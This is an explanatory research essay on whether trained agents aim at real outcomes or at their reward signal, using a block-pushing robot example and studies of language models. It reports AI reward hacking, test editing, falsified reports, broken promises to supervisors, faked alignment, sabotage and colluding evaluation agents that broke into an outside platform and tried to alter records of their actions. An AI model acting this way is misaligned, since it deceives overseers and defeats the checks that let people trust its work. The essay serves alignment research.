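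The simplest precaution is to hide the reward, but Cohen expects agents that can't see their reward after training to be of limited use in some settings, because they can't find out that they have misunderstood the task. An agent that learned to run right to reach a star, and then encounters a star on the left, could correct itself after one attempt if it saw the reward. Cohen also points out that information about the reward doesn't have to be a number. A chatbot might treat "perfect, that's great" from a user as evidence about its goal, and could then look for ways to get users to say this without having helped them.

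Hiding the reward from the policy may also make little difference if the reward is computed from the same camera that guides the robot, because a policy that has learned the scoring rule can work out the reward from the image. A separate camera for the reward would hide it more effectively, but the robot could then cover that camera without losing its own view.

If a network can see its score, a high score is another simple goal it could learn, just as our ancestors might have come to want light for its own sake. But agents that see their reward don't always learn to pursue it. The agent that followed a misleading partner between coloured spheres received its past rewards as input, and it kept following the partner while it lost points.

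A visible score could even help a policy that already has a goal about the block. If the robot feels an empty hole with its gripper and then sees a reward of 1, it has evidence that the camera is wrong. The policy could then stop trusting the image and push the block again, but only if its training had taught it that scores can be mistaken, and scores were never mistaken under the true-state reward.

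## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning aim at the task or at the check?

The block-pushing robot starts training with no concept of a score. A language model first learns to predict text, including text about tests, graders and cheating, so it could more easily come to aim at the score. Developers then give it problems, check its answers automatically and reward the ones that pass, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. As with the robot, the reward normally goes to the learning algorithm rather than to the model, but the model often has information that something will check its answers.

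### From exact checks to fallible ones

In a coding task, the true state is whether the program works, and the check measures this. Some checks come close to a true-state reward, while others are closer to a reward based on observations, like the camera over the hole.

| Check | What it examines | How wrong work could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | every step of a formal proof | the formal statement differs from the one people meant |
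| Game program | the final position in its own record | the program has a bug |
| Answer key | the final answer | the model guesses, or finds a pattern in the answers |
| Test suite | a program's output on chosen inputs | the code handles only those inputs, or the model edits the tests |
| Grading model | the text of the answer | the answer only looks right |

Only the proof checker and the game program give rewards much like those in the robot's simulator. An answer key can check the answer exactly, but not how the model reached it. Most research on *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted, uses test suites or grading models, so it offers only indirect evidence about what a model would learn from a true-state reward.

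Many coding checks are inexact, although *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the checks for mathematics and code as exact. For *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers asked three leading models to look for cheats in 1,860 tasks, without showing them the checking code. The models found cheats in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, they found cheats in 47 of 89. These figures show that cheating is possible in those tasks, but they don't measure how often models cheat without being asked to.

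Models cheat without being asked to, and often enough to distort measurements of their ability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. eWeek (2026) reported that METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

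A better grader reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two grading models used in training on medical and science questions. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference graders on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger one on 92%. Even with the stronger grader, the trained model kept gaining credit for points that the panel rejected.

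The effect of an imperfect check may depend on whether its errors are random. Suppose a check accepts correct answers with probability 0.95 and ordinary wrong answers with probability 0.2. Correct answers then earn 0.75 more on average, so training still favours them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work by Rad and colleagues in which random errors slowed training but did not change its outcome, as long as correct answers were accepted more often than wrong ones. But a trick that the check always accepts earns 1, which is 0.05 more than correct answers earn on average.

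*Wrong the Same Way* also reports that hacking increased when the same shortcut worked on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, because what a model learned on one prompt could no longer carry over to others. Working out what the grader rewards is a shortcut that works on almost any task, so we might expect training to strengthen it even where each particular cheat is rare.

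### An exact check that taught a position

A model can learn the wrong thing even from an answer key with no mistakes. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into four-option training questions. They made one version of the training set in which the correct answer was always option A, and another in which the options were shuffled. The reward depended on the letter the model chose and the format of its answer, and the answer key was correct in both versions.

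Ten models from three families were trained on multiple-choice questions, then tested on 135 new ones with shuffled options. After training with the correct answer always at A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, close to chance. After training on shuffled options, it got about 67% right. When the answer was always at A in training, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy also fell, from 82% to 31%, but some larger Qwen models kept high accuracy. A model can therefore learn the intended task even when a shortcut would earn every reward.

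Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. For example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. It did this on 19% of questions according to a program that searched its reasoning for the correct number, and on 66% according to an AI judge. The true rate is uncertain, but by both measures it was much higher than after training on shuffled options. A robot policy could likewise have an accurate belief about the block and still act on the image.

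The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 42 of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B.

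They then trained the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled options. Some recovered on the mathematics questions, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when killing was option A. Like the game agent that ran past the coin, these models had learned something that always accompanied the reward.

These results don't rule out a reward-directed goal, because a model with that goal would also choose A if it believed the answer key still favoured A. A simple habit of choosing A explains the results better, especially the choice of A on a question unrelated to mathematics. The first stage of training may have encouraged the habit, because the models answered with only a letter then, without reasoning first.

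### When models learn to cheat

The AI company Anthropic studied what else a model learns when its training rewards cheating. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat and also began to do harmful things that the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its trainers' aims, and trying to sabotage research code. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

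MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to prevent the spread: stopping the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. The last method, called *inoculation prompting*, lets the model learn the cheat without learning that it is acting against its developers' wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe inoculation as a partial remedy, citing work by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation could still lead to unwanted behaviour.

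An exact check would stop training from rewarding cheating, so it should prevent this kind of spread. But a model trained on exact checks might still exploit a fallible check when it meets one. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on tasks where cheating is impossible and another copy on similar tasks with faulty checks, then giving both copies new tasks where cheating is rewarded. No published study appears to have made this comparison using reinforcement learning on realistic tasks.

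The closest work addresses related questions. *Wrong the Same Way* cites Zhang's comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggests that the wrong programs a model writes after training are ones it already wrote before. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares training on an exact reward with training on seven deliberately damaged checks, and describes the patterns of behaviour that emerge during training. In a small informal check, GPT-4.1 mini cheated less than a reference model after fine-tuning only on scenarios that offered no way to cheat. But those scenarios were invented, and the prompt explained how the reward worked.

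A model's habits before reinforcement learning also matter. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can amplify cheating that a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning. Exact checks would not amplify the cheating, but they might not remove it either. If a model cheats only where it sees an opportunity, and its new tasks offer none, training never penalises the habit.

### Do models want the grader's approval?

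Højmark and colleagues studied OpenAI's o3 using their method of instilling opposite beliefs in two copies of a model. They tested four versions of o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

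| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues prefer to compare gaps in log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. It also grew on a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

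The team also measured whether the model sided with the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or European law when they conflicted over neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others. Its preferences among those others changed comparatively little, so the late version was not simply more suggestible.

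Models that had learned to cheat were even more sensitive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they passed by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

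In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI studied the reasoning o3 wrote out during the same training run. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about how its work would be graded or monitored, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. Yet the rate of successful cheating they observed in training stayed very low. They also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study and found no sign of the broader misbehaviour.

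o3 came to focus more on the grader during training, even though that training rarely rewarded cheating. This is the best evidence so far that an exact reward might not prevent a language model from developing reward-directed goals. The evidence is still indirect, because cheating was possible and OpenAI may have missed some of it.

The reasoning that Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote also helps to separate goals about reward from goals about observations. A coding agent often sees the results of its own tests. If it aimed only to see those tests pass, it would stop when they did. But on a task that was impossible to do properly, o3 considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. It would never see the results of those tests, so this reasoning fits a goal about reward better than a goal about observations.

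Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. Some of its reward therefore depended on that representation, but this doesn't show that the model valued the grader's approval.

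Their method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, because both would follow the grader while it had power over them. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, measured mostly on short coding tasks. It is still unknown whether any model wants approval for its own sake.

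Safety training may hide the tendency as well as reduce it. On the task with the falsified report, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in o3's original training to 2.7% in the released model, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether training had improved the model's reasons for behaving well or had only removed its reasons from its written reasoning. On the impossible coding task, reasoning about graders and oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

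### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI would score their work, rather than to steal answers.

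METR's investigators used AI models to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had little time to check the models' labels and found the two motives hard to separate.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do in the permitted way. Before the attack, they had found a way to produce an answer that the scorer would accept. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to make the answer seem legitimate. At least a fifth of the agents that METR examined were interested in altering the record of their own actions.

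This looks like a goal about the score. An agent that wanted only the correct answer would already have had it, and one that wanted to do the task as instructed would have reported that it couldn't. These agents instead planned around what they believed about the scorer, even when those beliefs were wrong.

A learned habit of finding out what the tests require could produce much of the same behaviour. Instructions for coding tasks are often incomplete, and the tests determine what the program must do. A model with this habit will therefore do better in training, whether it aims at the task or the score. On an impossible task, the model may keep looking even though there is nothing useful to find. A commenter on the essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) adds that training never reinforces honestly giving up, because giving up earns no reward.

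Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for other agents. This is hard to explain if each agent only wanted to raise its own score, although some reasoned that they had little chance of passing anyway. They may have cared about the whole group's scores, or they may have cooperated out of habit, since OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some cases. METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour.

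### A flexible goal or a reflex?

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, by nostalgebraist, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A model that pursues reward should drop a behaviour that it learns no longer pleases anyone, while a model with a reflex will carry on. Nostalgebraist's example of a reflex is the tendency of Anthropic's Claude Opus to make its work look more successful than it is. The model readily understands that a user dislikes this, but getting it to stop is almost impossible.

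In the comments, a researcher who had worked on the o3 experiments replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants. Nostalgebraist accepted this and said that whether users see such behaviour depends on the context. The evidence supports a mixture of reflex and adaptation to the grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept choosing option A regardless of its content, which looks like a reflex. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed reflex can't explain.

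Another commenter suggested that the type of grader affects which strategy a model learns. If the model can guess exactly what earns reward, it may put all its effort into that. If the grader uses many criteria that the model can't predict, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. An exact check could have a similar effect, because even though the model can predict it perfectly, it can pass only by doing the task. With either grader, as in the robot's simulator, a model that aims for a high score would behave well during training.

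### What language models know beforehand

The CoinRun agent may never have formed a concept of the coin as its goal, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face could describe what they were supposed to do. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it. They therefore didn't join because they misunderstood what the designers wanted.

A language model that already knows about tasks and graders before reinforcement learning can more easily learn a goal about either one. Turner hoped that early rewards would strengthen a robot's existing concept of a diamond. Rewards for correct programs could similarly strengthen a language model's concept of a working program. But they could equally strengthen its concept of passing a check. If the check passes every working program and no others, the model earns the same rewards whichever concept it acts on.

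A robot that starts from random weights is probably less likely than o3 to develop goals about reward, because nothing in its simulator would help it form the idea of a grader. It may be more likely to develop goals about images, because it learns to respond to pixels first. If engineers instead build the robot's policy on a pretrained language model, as in the viewpoint experiments, the policy could start with concepts of both blocks and graders. Evidence from language models would then be much more relevant, particularly if the policy can recognise that it is in a training simulator.

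## How could training and testing separate the two kinds of goal?

If engineers can't tell whether the block-pushing robot's goal is a filled hole or an image of one, the most direct method is to add ways of faking the image to the simulator and keep computing the reward from the block's coordinates. In some episodes, a picture of a filled hole lies within the arm's reach. In others, there is a screen, a switch that freezes the camera, or a cable that carries images from a camera over another table. Faking the image gets no reward, so a robot that aims at the image loses return whenever it fakes one.

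The robot learns from these opportunities only if it takes them. If raising the picture requires two unlikely movements, the robot may almost never raise it by accident. The engineers can start episodes with the picture already in the gripper, so that only one unlikely movement remains. If that movement has a probability of 0.001 per episode, 10,000 episodes will contain about ten attempts.

Suppose that after this training the robot leaves every picture, screen, switch and cable alone. It may want the block in the hole. It may want the image of a filled hole but have learned four exceptions, one for each device. Or it may want the image but have learned never to interfere with the camera. A test with a device that never appeared in training would expose a robot that had learned only the four exceptions. But a robot with a general rule against interfering would still pass, because the rule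 covers every fake image it could make for itself.

### Arbital's toy problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a fuller version of this training in Arbital's entry on environmental goals. The variables below come from that entry, and the last column applies them to the robot.

| Variable | Role | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | the hidden fact the designers care about | whether the block is in the hole |
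| E₂ to Eₘ | other hidden facts that vary from the start | positions of the block and arm |
| Eₘ₊₁ to Eₙ | hidden facts that stay at zero at first | pictures over the lens, frozen images, swapped cables |
| S | the agent's main input | the camera image |
| A | the agent's action | motor commands |
| R | the reward the agent receives | a score computed from the camera |
| Q | a temporary signal that a reward was fake | a message from the simulator |

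At first, the designers limit the agent's actions, for instance by clipping each number in A to the range 0 to 0.5. Within those limits, the agent can't affect any of Eₘ₊₁ through Eₙ, and R equals E₁. The robot's motors might be strong enough to slide the block but too weak to lift a picture.

The designers then widen the range of actions several times. Each widening gives the agent a new shortcut, a way to obtain R that is easier than the intended task and doesn't bring about E₁. During the early widenings, Q marks rewards obtained this way as fake. Later the designers change the learning algorithm, switch Q off and keep widening the range. The agent succeeds if it doesn't take the shortcuts added after Q is switched off.

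Two conditions rule out trivial solutions. First, the agent must get better at the real task as its range grows, because otherwise the designers could pass the test by switching off learning. If stronger motors let the robot push the block in with five steps instead of ten, its true return should rise from 0.8 to 0.85. Second, no sensor can stay permanently beyond the agent's reach, because the agent could then pass by optimizing that sensor's readings. This applies to Q too, so the agent must eventually become able to interfere with Q.

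Q is easy to supply in a simulator. Cancelling every reward that Q marks as fake leaves a true-state reward, so the early widenings amount to training on true-state reward while giving the AI chances to tamper. Switching Q off corresponds to moving the robot to a real table and continuing to train it on the camera's score. Ordinary training would then reinforce any fake the robot tried, which may be why the designers have to change the algorithm at that point. Yudkowsky does not say what the new algorithm is.

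The entry describes the toy problem as untested, but later experiments cover parts of it. For example, the REALab simulator gave agents a reward they could corrupt, but its designers did not expand the range of actions available to the agents in stages.

#### When someone else interferes

Yudkowsky doubts that this training would teach an agent to aim at facts about the world. It might only teach the agent to avoid "a particular kind of self-originated interference". He would test this by having somebody else interfere with the reward button and checking whether the agent still works for apricots.

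To test the robot, a visitor could hang a picture of a filled hole in front of the lens while the hole is empty. A robot that wants the block in the hole will still push it in, provided it saw the visitor hang the picture. A robot that wants the image of a filled hole and avoids interfering with the camera will stop, because it already has the image without breaking any rule. The first robot also has a reason to take the picture down, since a clear view helps it push the block, but a blanket rule against touching the camera would forbid this.

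Yudkowsky has more hope for a second approach, in which the agent identifies the hidden cause of its observations and aims at that. Statisticians already infer hidden causes with methods such as Bayesian networks, which represent how variables influence one another. The agent would have to identify E₁ while it was passive and its signals were reliable, then keep aiming at E₁ once it could break the link between E₁ and its sensors. In a simulator, true-state rewards can single out E₁ during the passive stage only if the camera sometimes fails without any action by the robot.

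### Finding the episodes that matter

Episodes that separate the two goals may be too rare to affect ordinary training, which maximizes average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested a different objective, *minimax expected regret*. Regret is how far the policy's return falls below the best possible return in an episode. An adversary chooses training episodes where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy learns to reduce it.

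If the policy can observe everything relevant about its situation, some policy has no regret in any episode, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. This guarantees that a policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of episodes. An observation-directed robot has a regret of 0.82 in every episode with a picture in reach, so it fails this standard for any ε below 0.82, even if only one episode in a million has a picture.

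Real training only approximates this objective. In one method, the adversary stores episodes where the policy seems to have high regret and replays them. In another, it also edits stored episodes to make new ones. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of mazes separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. With exact regret values, the editing method worked in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share the team tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

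The mouse learned the wrong goal when no training maze separated the two goals and the adversary's edits couldn't create one. If the edits could create such mazes, the method could prevent this even when none existed at the start. An editor that moves pictures around the table could bring one within the robot's reach, but it would never produce a fault in the camera's memory.

Wrong estimates of regret also caused failures. When the adversary could not calculate regret exactly, it estimated it by subtracting the policy's current average return from the highest return any attempt had achieved in the episode. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance when chests were scarce, and the editing method then did worse than ordinary training. The estimate would also be too low for a robot that has always faked the image. The robot's best and current returns in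 an episode with a picture would both be −0.02, so its estimated regret would be zero instead of 0.82. Engineers could catch this error by running the same episode with the picture removed, where the robot would get a return of 0.8.

The reward must also be correct in the rare episodes. If it were based on the camera, the best return in an episode with a picture would be 0.98, so honest work would have a regret of 0.18. The adversary would then select episodes with pictures, and training on them would teach the robot to use the pictures.

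A robot that can't see everything relevant has to accept some regret. Suppose an episode starts with an image of a filled hole, which might be genuine or a picture over an empty hole. Feeling inside the hole lowers the return by 0.01, and filling an empty hole raises it by 0.8. A robot that never checks has a regret of 0.8 when the image is fake, while one that always checks has a regret of 0.01 in either case. Minimax training favours checking however rare fakes are. Training on average return favours it only if more than 1.25% of these images are fake, because 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01. A robot that doesn't check may still want the block in the hole but have learned that fakes are too rare to justify checking.

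#### Asking which goal was meant

Designers can sometimes let an agent explore new situations for which they have no reward. Armstrong and colleagues, at the company Aligned AI, tried this with CoinRun. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had moved, without reward, and their algorithm produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. One matched reaching the right-hand end and the other matched getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one image for each.

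After the person chose the coin and the agent trained further on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. The standard agent got it in 59.1%, and an agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

This would be harder with the robot, because a good picture of a filled hole looks just like a filled hole, whereas a coin and a wall look different. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm also judged reward from two consecutive images and the agent's action, so it could not have accounted for a picture put up earlier. The person would need to see the whole episode, or the simulator's record of the block's position.

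### Rewarding beliefs instead of images

In the last stage of Arbital's toy problem, the designers need a reward that doesn't depend directly on the camera or require the simulator. They could compute it from the robot's belief state. If the robot's model gives a probability b that the block is in the hole, its reward is b. As with the history reward, the robot should then gain nothing by holding a picture up to the camera.

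Hibbard proposed a reward of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* to deal with the *delusion box*, a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. The box lets an agent apply any function to its observations. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, and honest work earns an average reward of r out of a possible 1. Using the box is worth at least P, while honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). If r is 0.8, an agent that wants observed reward will prefer the box once P exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. It can reach that level of confidence by exploring.

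Hibbard's agent instead judges its situation by the model it has learned. If q is the most probable model given its history h, the agent calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden variables. The delusion box changes what the agent sees without improving those variables, so the agent gains nothing from it. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight. Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen, and judges their happiness from a mental model of them instead of from a current observation.

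The designer has to write u before the agent has learned q. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a description or a set of images, to match to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A specification made of photographs could also match the wrong thing, because photographs of filled holes fit a variable for "the camera shows a filled hole" just as well as one for "the hole is filled".

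The designer therefore needs a way to read the agent's beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* avoids this problem by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and leaves the harder case, where the variables differ, to future work. With a simulator, engineers can use its true labels to train a small network that reads b from the robot's internal activity. But that network, like the reporter in the report on eliciting latent knowledge, could learn to output what the camera shows instead of b.

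The beliefs must also be hard to fool. On average, an honest push leads to b = 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 0.1, for a return of 0.8. A two-step fake does better if it raises b above 0.82, so further training would reward the robot for any trick that caused such a large error in its own model's belief. If the same reward also trained the model, the model could learn to always output a high b, so it needs separate training on accurate prediction.

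Everitt and colleagues treat Hibbard's idea as a way to stop agents tampering with the inputs to their reward, but point out that Hibbard demonstrated it only in specific cases. They analyze which incentives each design removes. Removing the incentive to tamper would make further training safer, but it would not guarantee that a policy trained on b learns to want the block in the hole, because b is another signal that the policy might come to want for its own sake.

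### Editing a goal inside a network

Researchers can also look for the goal itself. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

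In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, a simple model that used three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team controlled for path length. Like Turner's imagined robot, the network seems to have had several motives that became active in different situations.

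Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the cheese's position. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, the team replaced their values with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

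The team then set one of the 32,768 numbers in the middle of the network to 5.5, at a chosen position. The mouse often headed for that position and ignored the real cheese. The method couldn't send the mouse everywhere, and moving the real cheese steered it more reliably, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the team did not find.

Like the earlier tests in these mazes, this experiment can't show whether the edited number represents the cheese's position in the maze or its position in the image.

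A similar edit could separate the two kinds of goal in a robot with memory. Suppose researchers found one internal variable for whether the block is in the hole and another for what the camera will show. They could freeze the camera image, let the robot discover this, and then change only the block variable from "out" to "in". A robot with a goal about the world should then stop pushing, while one with a goal about its observations should carry on as before, because the block's position no longer affects the image. The researchers would have to check that their edit hadn't also changed the robot's prediction of the image, which might happen if the network stored the two variables together.

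### Detecting tampered measurements

A network that predicts measurements accurately may already represent whether someone has tampered with them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing whether researchers can extract this information. Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* part, where they are sometimes fake. The training data include the measurements but don't label the fake ones.

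One dataset consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". The diamond can be gone even when all three measurements are positive, for instance because a command has replaced the function that prints the description. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted training programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone.

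The main score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen genuine success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A detector trained on the true labels gives the best possible result.

| Set | What the detector must judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether the diamond is still there | four methods beat the simple ones |
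| Generated stories | whether an AI in a story will really make its target profit | the best method was far from perfect |
| Text properties | whether a passage meets a condition | the best method clearly beat the simple ones |
| Function correctness | whether a program is correct | simple methods did best |

One of the more successful methods uses cases where the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, so a simple classifier is trained on these cases to recognize tampering in the network's internal activity. It then checks for the same pattern in cases where every measurement is positive. On the generated stories, this method did best, while some simpler ones scored well below 0.5, which means they usually ranked fakes above genuine successes.

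Roger and colleagues report conflicting results for the diamond set. In their discussion, the best methods fall well short of the detector trained on true labels, but in their summary table, four of them come close to it. In the last set, the networks had trouble predicting the programs' test results even without tampering. They ranked a random passed test above a random failed one with a probability of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the measurements in the diamond set. A network that can't predict the measurements well may not contain enough information about tampering for any method to extract.

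Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later applied an improved version of the CoinRun algorithm to these benchmarks. The algorithm trains several classifiers that agree on the trusted examples, then finds the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. The researchers report competitive results without using any measurements from the untrusted part. The method needs a minimum estimate of how often the classifiers should disagree, and in tests on other data it did badly when that estimate was higher than the true rate.

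For the robot, the trusted data could be the simulator's labelled episodes and the untrusted data could be unlabelled recordings from the real table. If some recordings contained fake images, one classifier might learn to detect filled holes and another to detect images of filled holes. A few inspections by hand would then show which classifier had learned which.

*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post announcing the benchmarks, argues that developers could train an AI not to tamper if they could draw out its knowledge of tampering. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center similarly aims to detect when a model predicts an image of a safe diamond because someone will tamper with the cameras. But the detector in REALab stopped working once an agent trained against it. It may be safer to use a detector to test policies but not to compute their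 reward.

These benchmarks test what information a network has, but a robot can detect that an image is fake even if its goals don't depend on whether the image is real. An experiment can reveal those goals only by giving the robot a choice.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment would use a simulated robot with a camera, touch sensors in its gripper and a network with memory. The researchers would prepare eight classes of camera failure, such as covered lenses, frozen images and swapped cables. The robot could cause the failure itself in some episodes and would watch someone else cause it in others. The researchers would reserve two whole classes, say frozen images and swapped cables, for testing.

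Before giving any reward, the researchers would train one network to predict images and touch readings in episodes that included all eight classes. Every robot would start from this network, so each would have learned what a frozen camera does, although no reward had depended on one. They would check this by reading the block's position from the network's internal activity during each kind of failure. Without this step, a robot that stopped in front of a frozen image might only have been wrong about where the block was.

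They would then train three groups of robots with the same network design and the same number of episodes:

- **State group:** a true-state reward, in episodes with the other six classes of failure.
- **Camera group:** a camera-based reward, in the same kinds of episodes.
- **No-failure group:** episodes in which the camera is always right.

The last group needs only one reward because, if the camera never fails, the true-state and camera-based rewards are equal in every episode. Two robots trained from the same random seed, one on each reward, would become identical.

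The researchers would stop training and give every policy two tests using the reserved failures. In one, the robot could freeze the camera on an image of a filled hole in fewer steps than it takes to push the block. In the other, the robot would watch someone else freeze the camera on that image while the hole was empty. The camera group should fake the image in the first test. If it didn't, the fake would probably be too hard to discover or carry out, and honest behaviour by the other groups would be weak evidence about their goals.

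| Leaves its own chance to fake alone | Pushes the block after someone else's fake | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a goal about the block |
| yes | no | a goal about the image, with a rule against interfering |
| no | no | a goal about the image, with exceptions for the fakes met in training |
| no | yes | separate motives for the image and the block |

If the no-failure group passed both tests, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's and Turner's view that reward tends to attach to real events and objects. If it failed while the state group passed, the arguments about simplicity and shortcuts would look right, and including tampering opportunities in training would look like an effective remedy. If both groups failed, the robots would seem to learn only narrow lessons even from varied opportunities. The researchers could then repeat the state group's training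 with one, two or four classes of failure. Steady improvement on the reserved classes as the number of training classes increased would suggest that the robots were replacing separate exceptions with a general rule.

A reward-directed robot could also pass both tests if it believed that its reward still came from the block's coordinates. To detect this, the researchers could build the policy on a language model and use the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would give two copies of the policy different documents, one set implying that the score comes from the simulator's state and the other that it comes from the camera. If only the copy with the camera documents faked the image, that copy would be following the reward.

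Finally, the researchers would resume training in all three groups with a camera-based reward and count the opportunities each robot had before it faked the image half the time. The earlier formula for how quickly faking spreads predicts this number from how often the robot faked at the start. If the state group took about as long as predicted, its goal would have delayed tampering only by making the first attempts rare. If it took much longer, something else would also have delayed tampering, such as a tendency to avoid situations where it could fake the image.

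Each group would need many random seeds, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change which goal an agent learns. If each group had 100 robots, and 50% passed in one group and 70% in the other, the difference would be about three standard errors. A difference of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.
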